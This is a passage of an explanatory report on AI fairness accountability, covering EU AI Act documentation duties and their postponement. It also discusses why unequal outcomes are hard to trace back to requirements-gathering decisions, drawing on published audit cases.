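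If these rules applied to the insurer's software, its provider would have to document that the model predicts spending and uses it as a measure of need. A regulator could then question that assumption without access to the code. But the Act doesn't expressly require a record of the rejected alternatives or the stakeholder's original statement, so a provider could comply and still omit the earliest part of the trace. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, goes further in one respect by asking developers to justify a decision not to correct unfair results, as well as any correction they make.

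The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this law postponed the sections containing these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development.

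### Where the trail breaks

Many projects keep few records that could link an unequal outcome to a decision. Some of the practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed had no official record of fairness requirements. Staff can try to reconstruct the reasons later, but the people who knew them may have left, and those who remain may give a better reason than the one they had at the time. A brief note written when the decision is made is therefore more useful than a long report written after a scandal.

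Other requirements were never consciously decided, so there was no reasoning to record. No one at the outpatient clinic chose to exclude patients who cannot take a voice call. Passi and Barocas could describe how CarCorp's target shifted only because one of them worked at its parent company. A counterfactual audit can still test an unspoken assumption, for instance by adding text messages and comparing who attends, but only after somebody notices the assumption.

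An organization that buys its software may be unable to trace an unequal outcome to the decision behind it, because it may not know what the model predicts. The AI Act gives regulators access to a provider's technical documentation, but customers receive only instructions for use. A buyer that wants to know what target the provider chose, why it chose it and which alternatives it rejected should therefore ask for this information in the contract. Even without it, the buyer can compare the model's scores with its own health records, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

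Missing demographic data can prevent an audit from starting. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues call this a legal conundrum, because EU law prohibits discrimination while data protection rules restrict collecting the sensitive data that would reveal it. Their planned synthetic data could help show that a branch in the code depends on age. But synthetic data contain only the patterns put into them, so they cannot reveal an unknown gap among real patients. The Omnibus eases the legal conflict somewhat. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases.

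The best-documented cases also do not trace an unequal outcome back to elicitation. The study by Obermeyer and colleagues starts after the manufacturer had chosen the target, and the one by Passi and Barocas ends before anyone used the model. England's exam grades have the longest public record, which covers the minister's direction, the consultation, the formula and the grades. It does not show whether different answers to the consultation would have led to a different formula.

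None of the three connects a measured disparity to a particular interview question or a missing invitation. Such a link would be hard to prove even with good records, because an auditor can retrain a model but cannot rerun the clinic's original workshop with the night-shift workers present. The closest substitute is to hold a new workshop with the people who were absent and rebuild the system from their requirements, although knowing how the first version affected them may change what they ask for.
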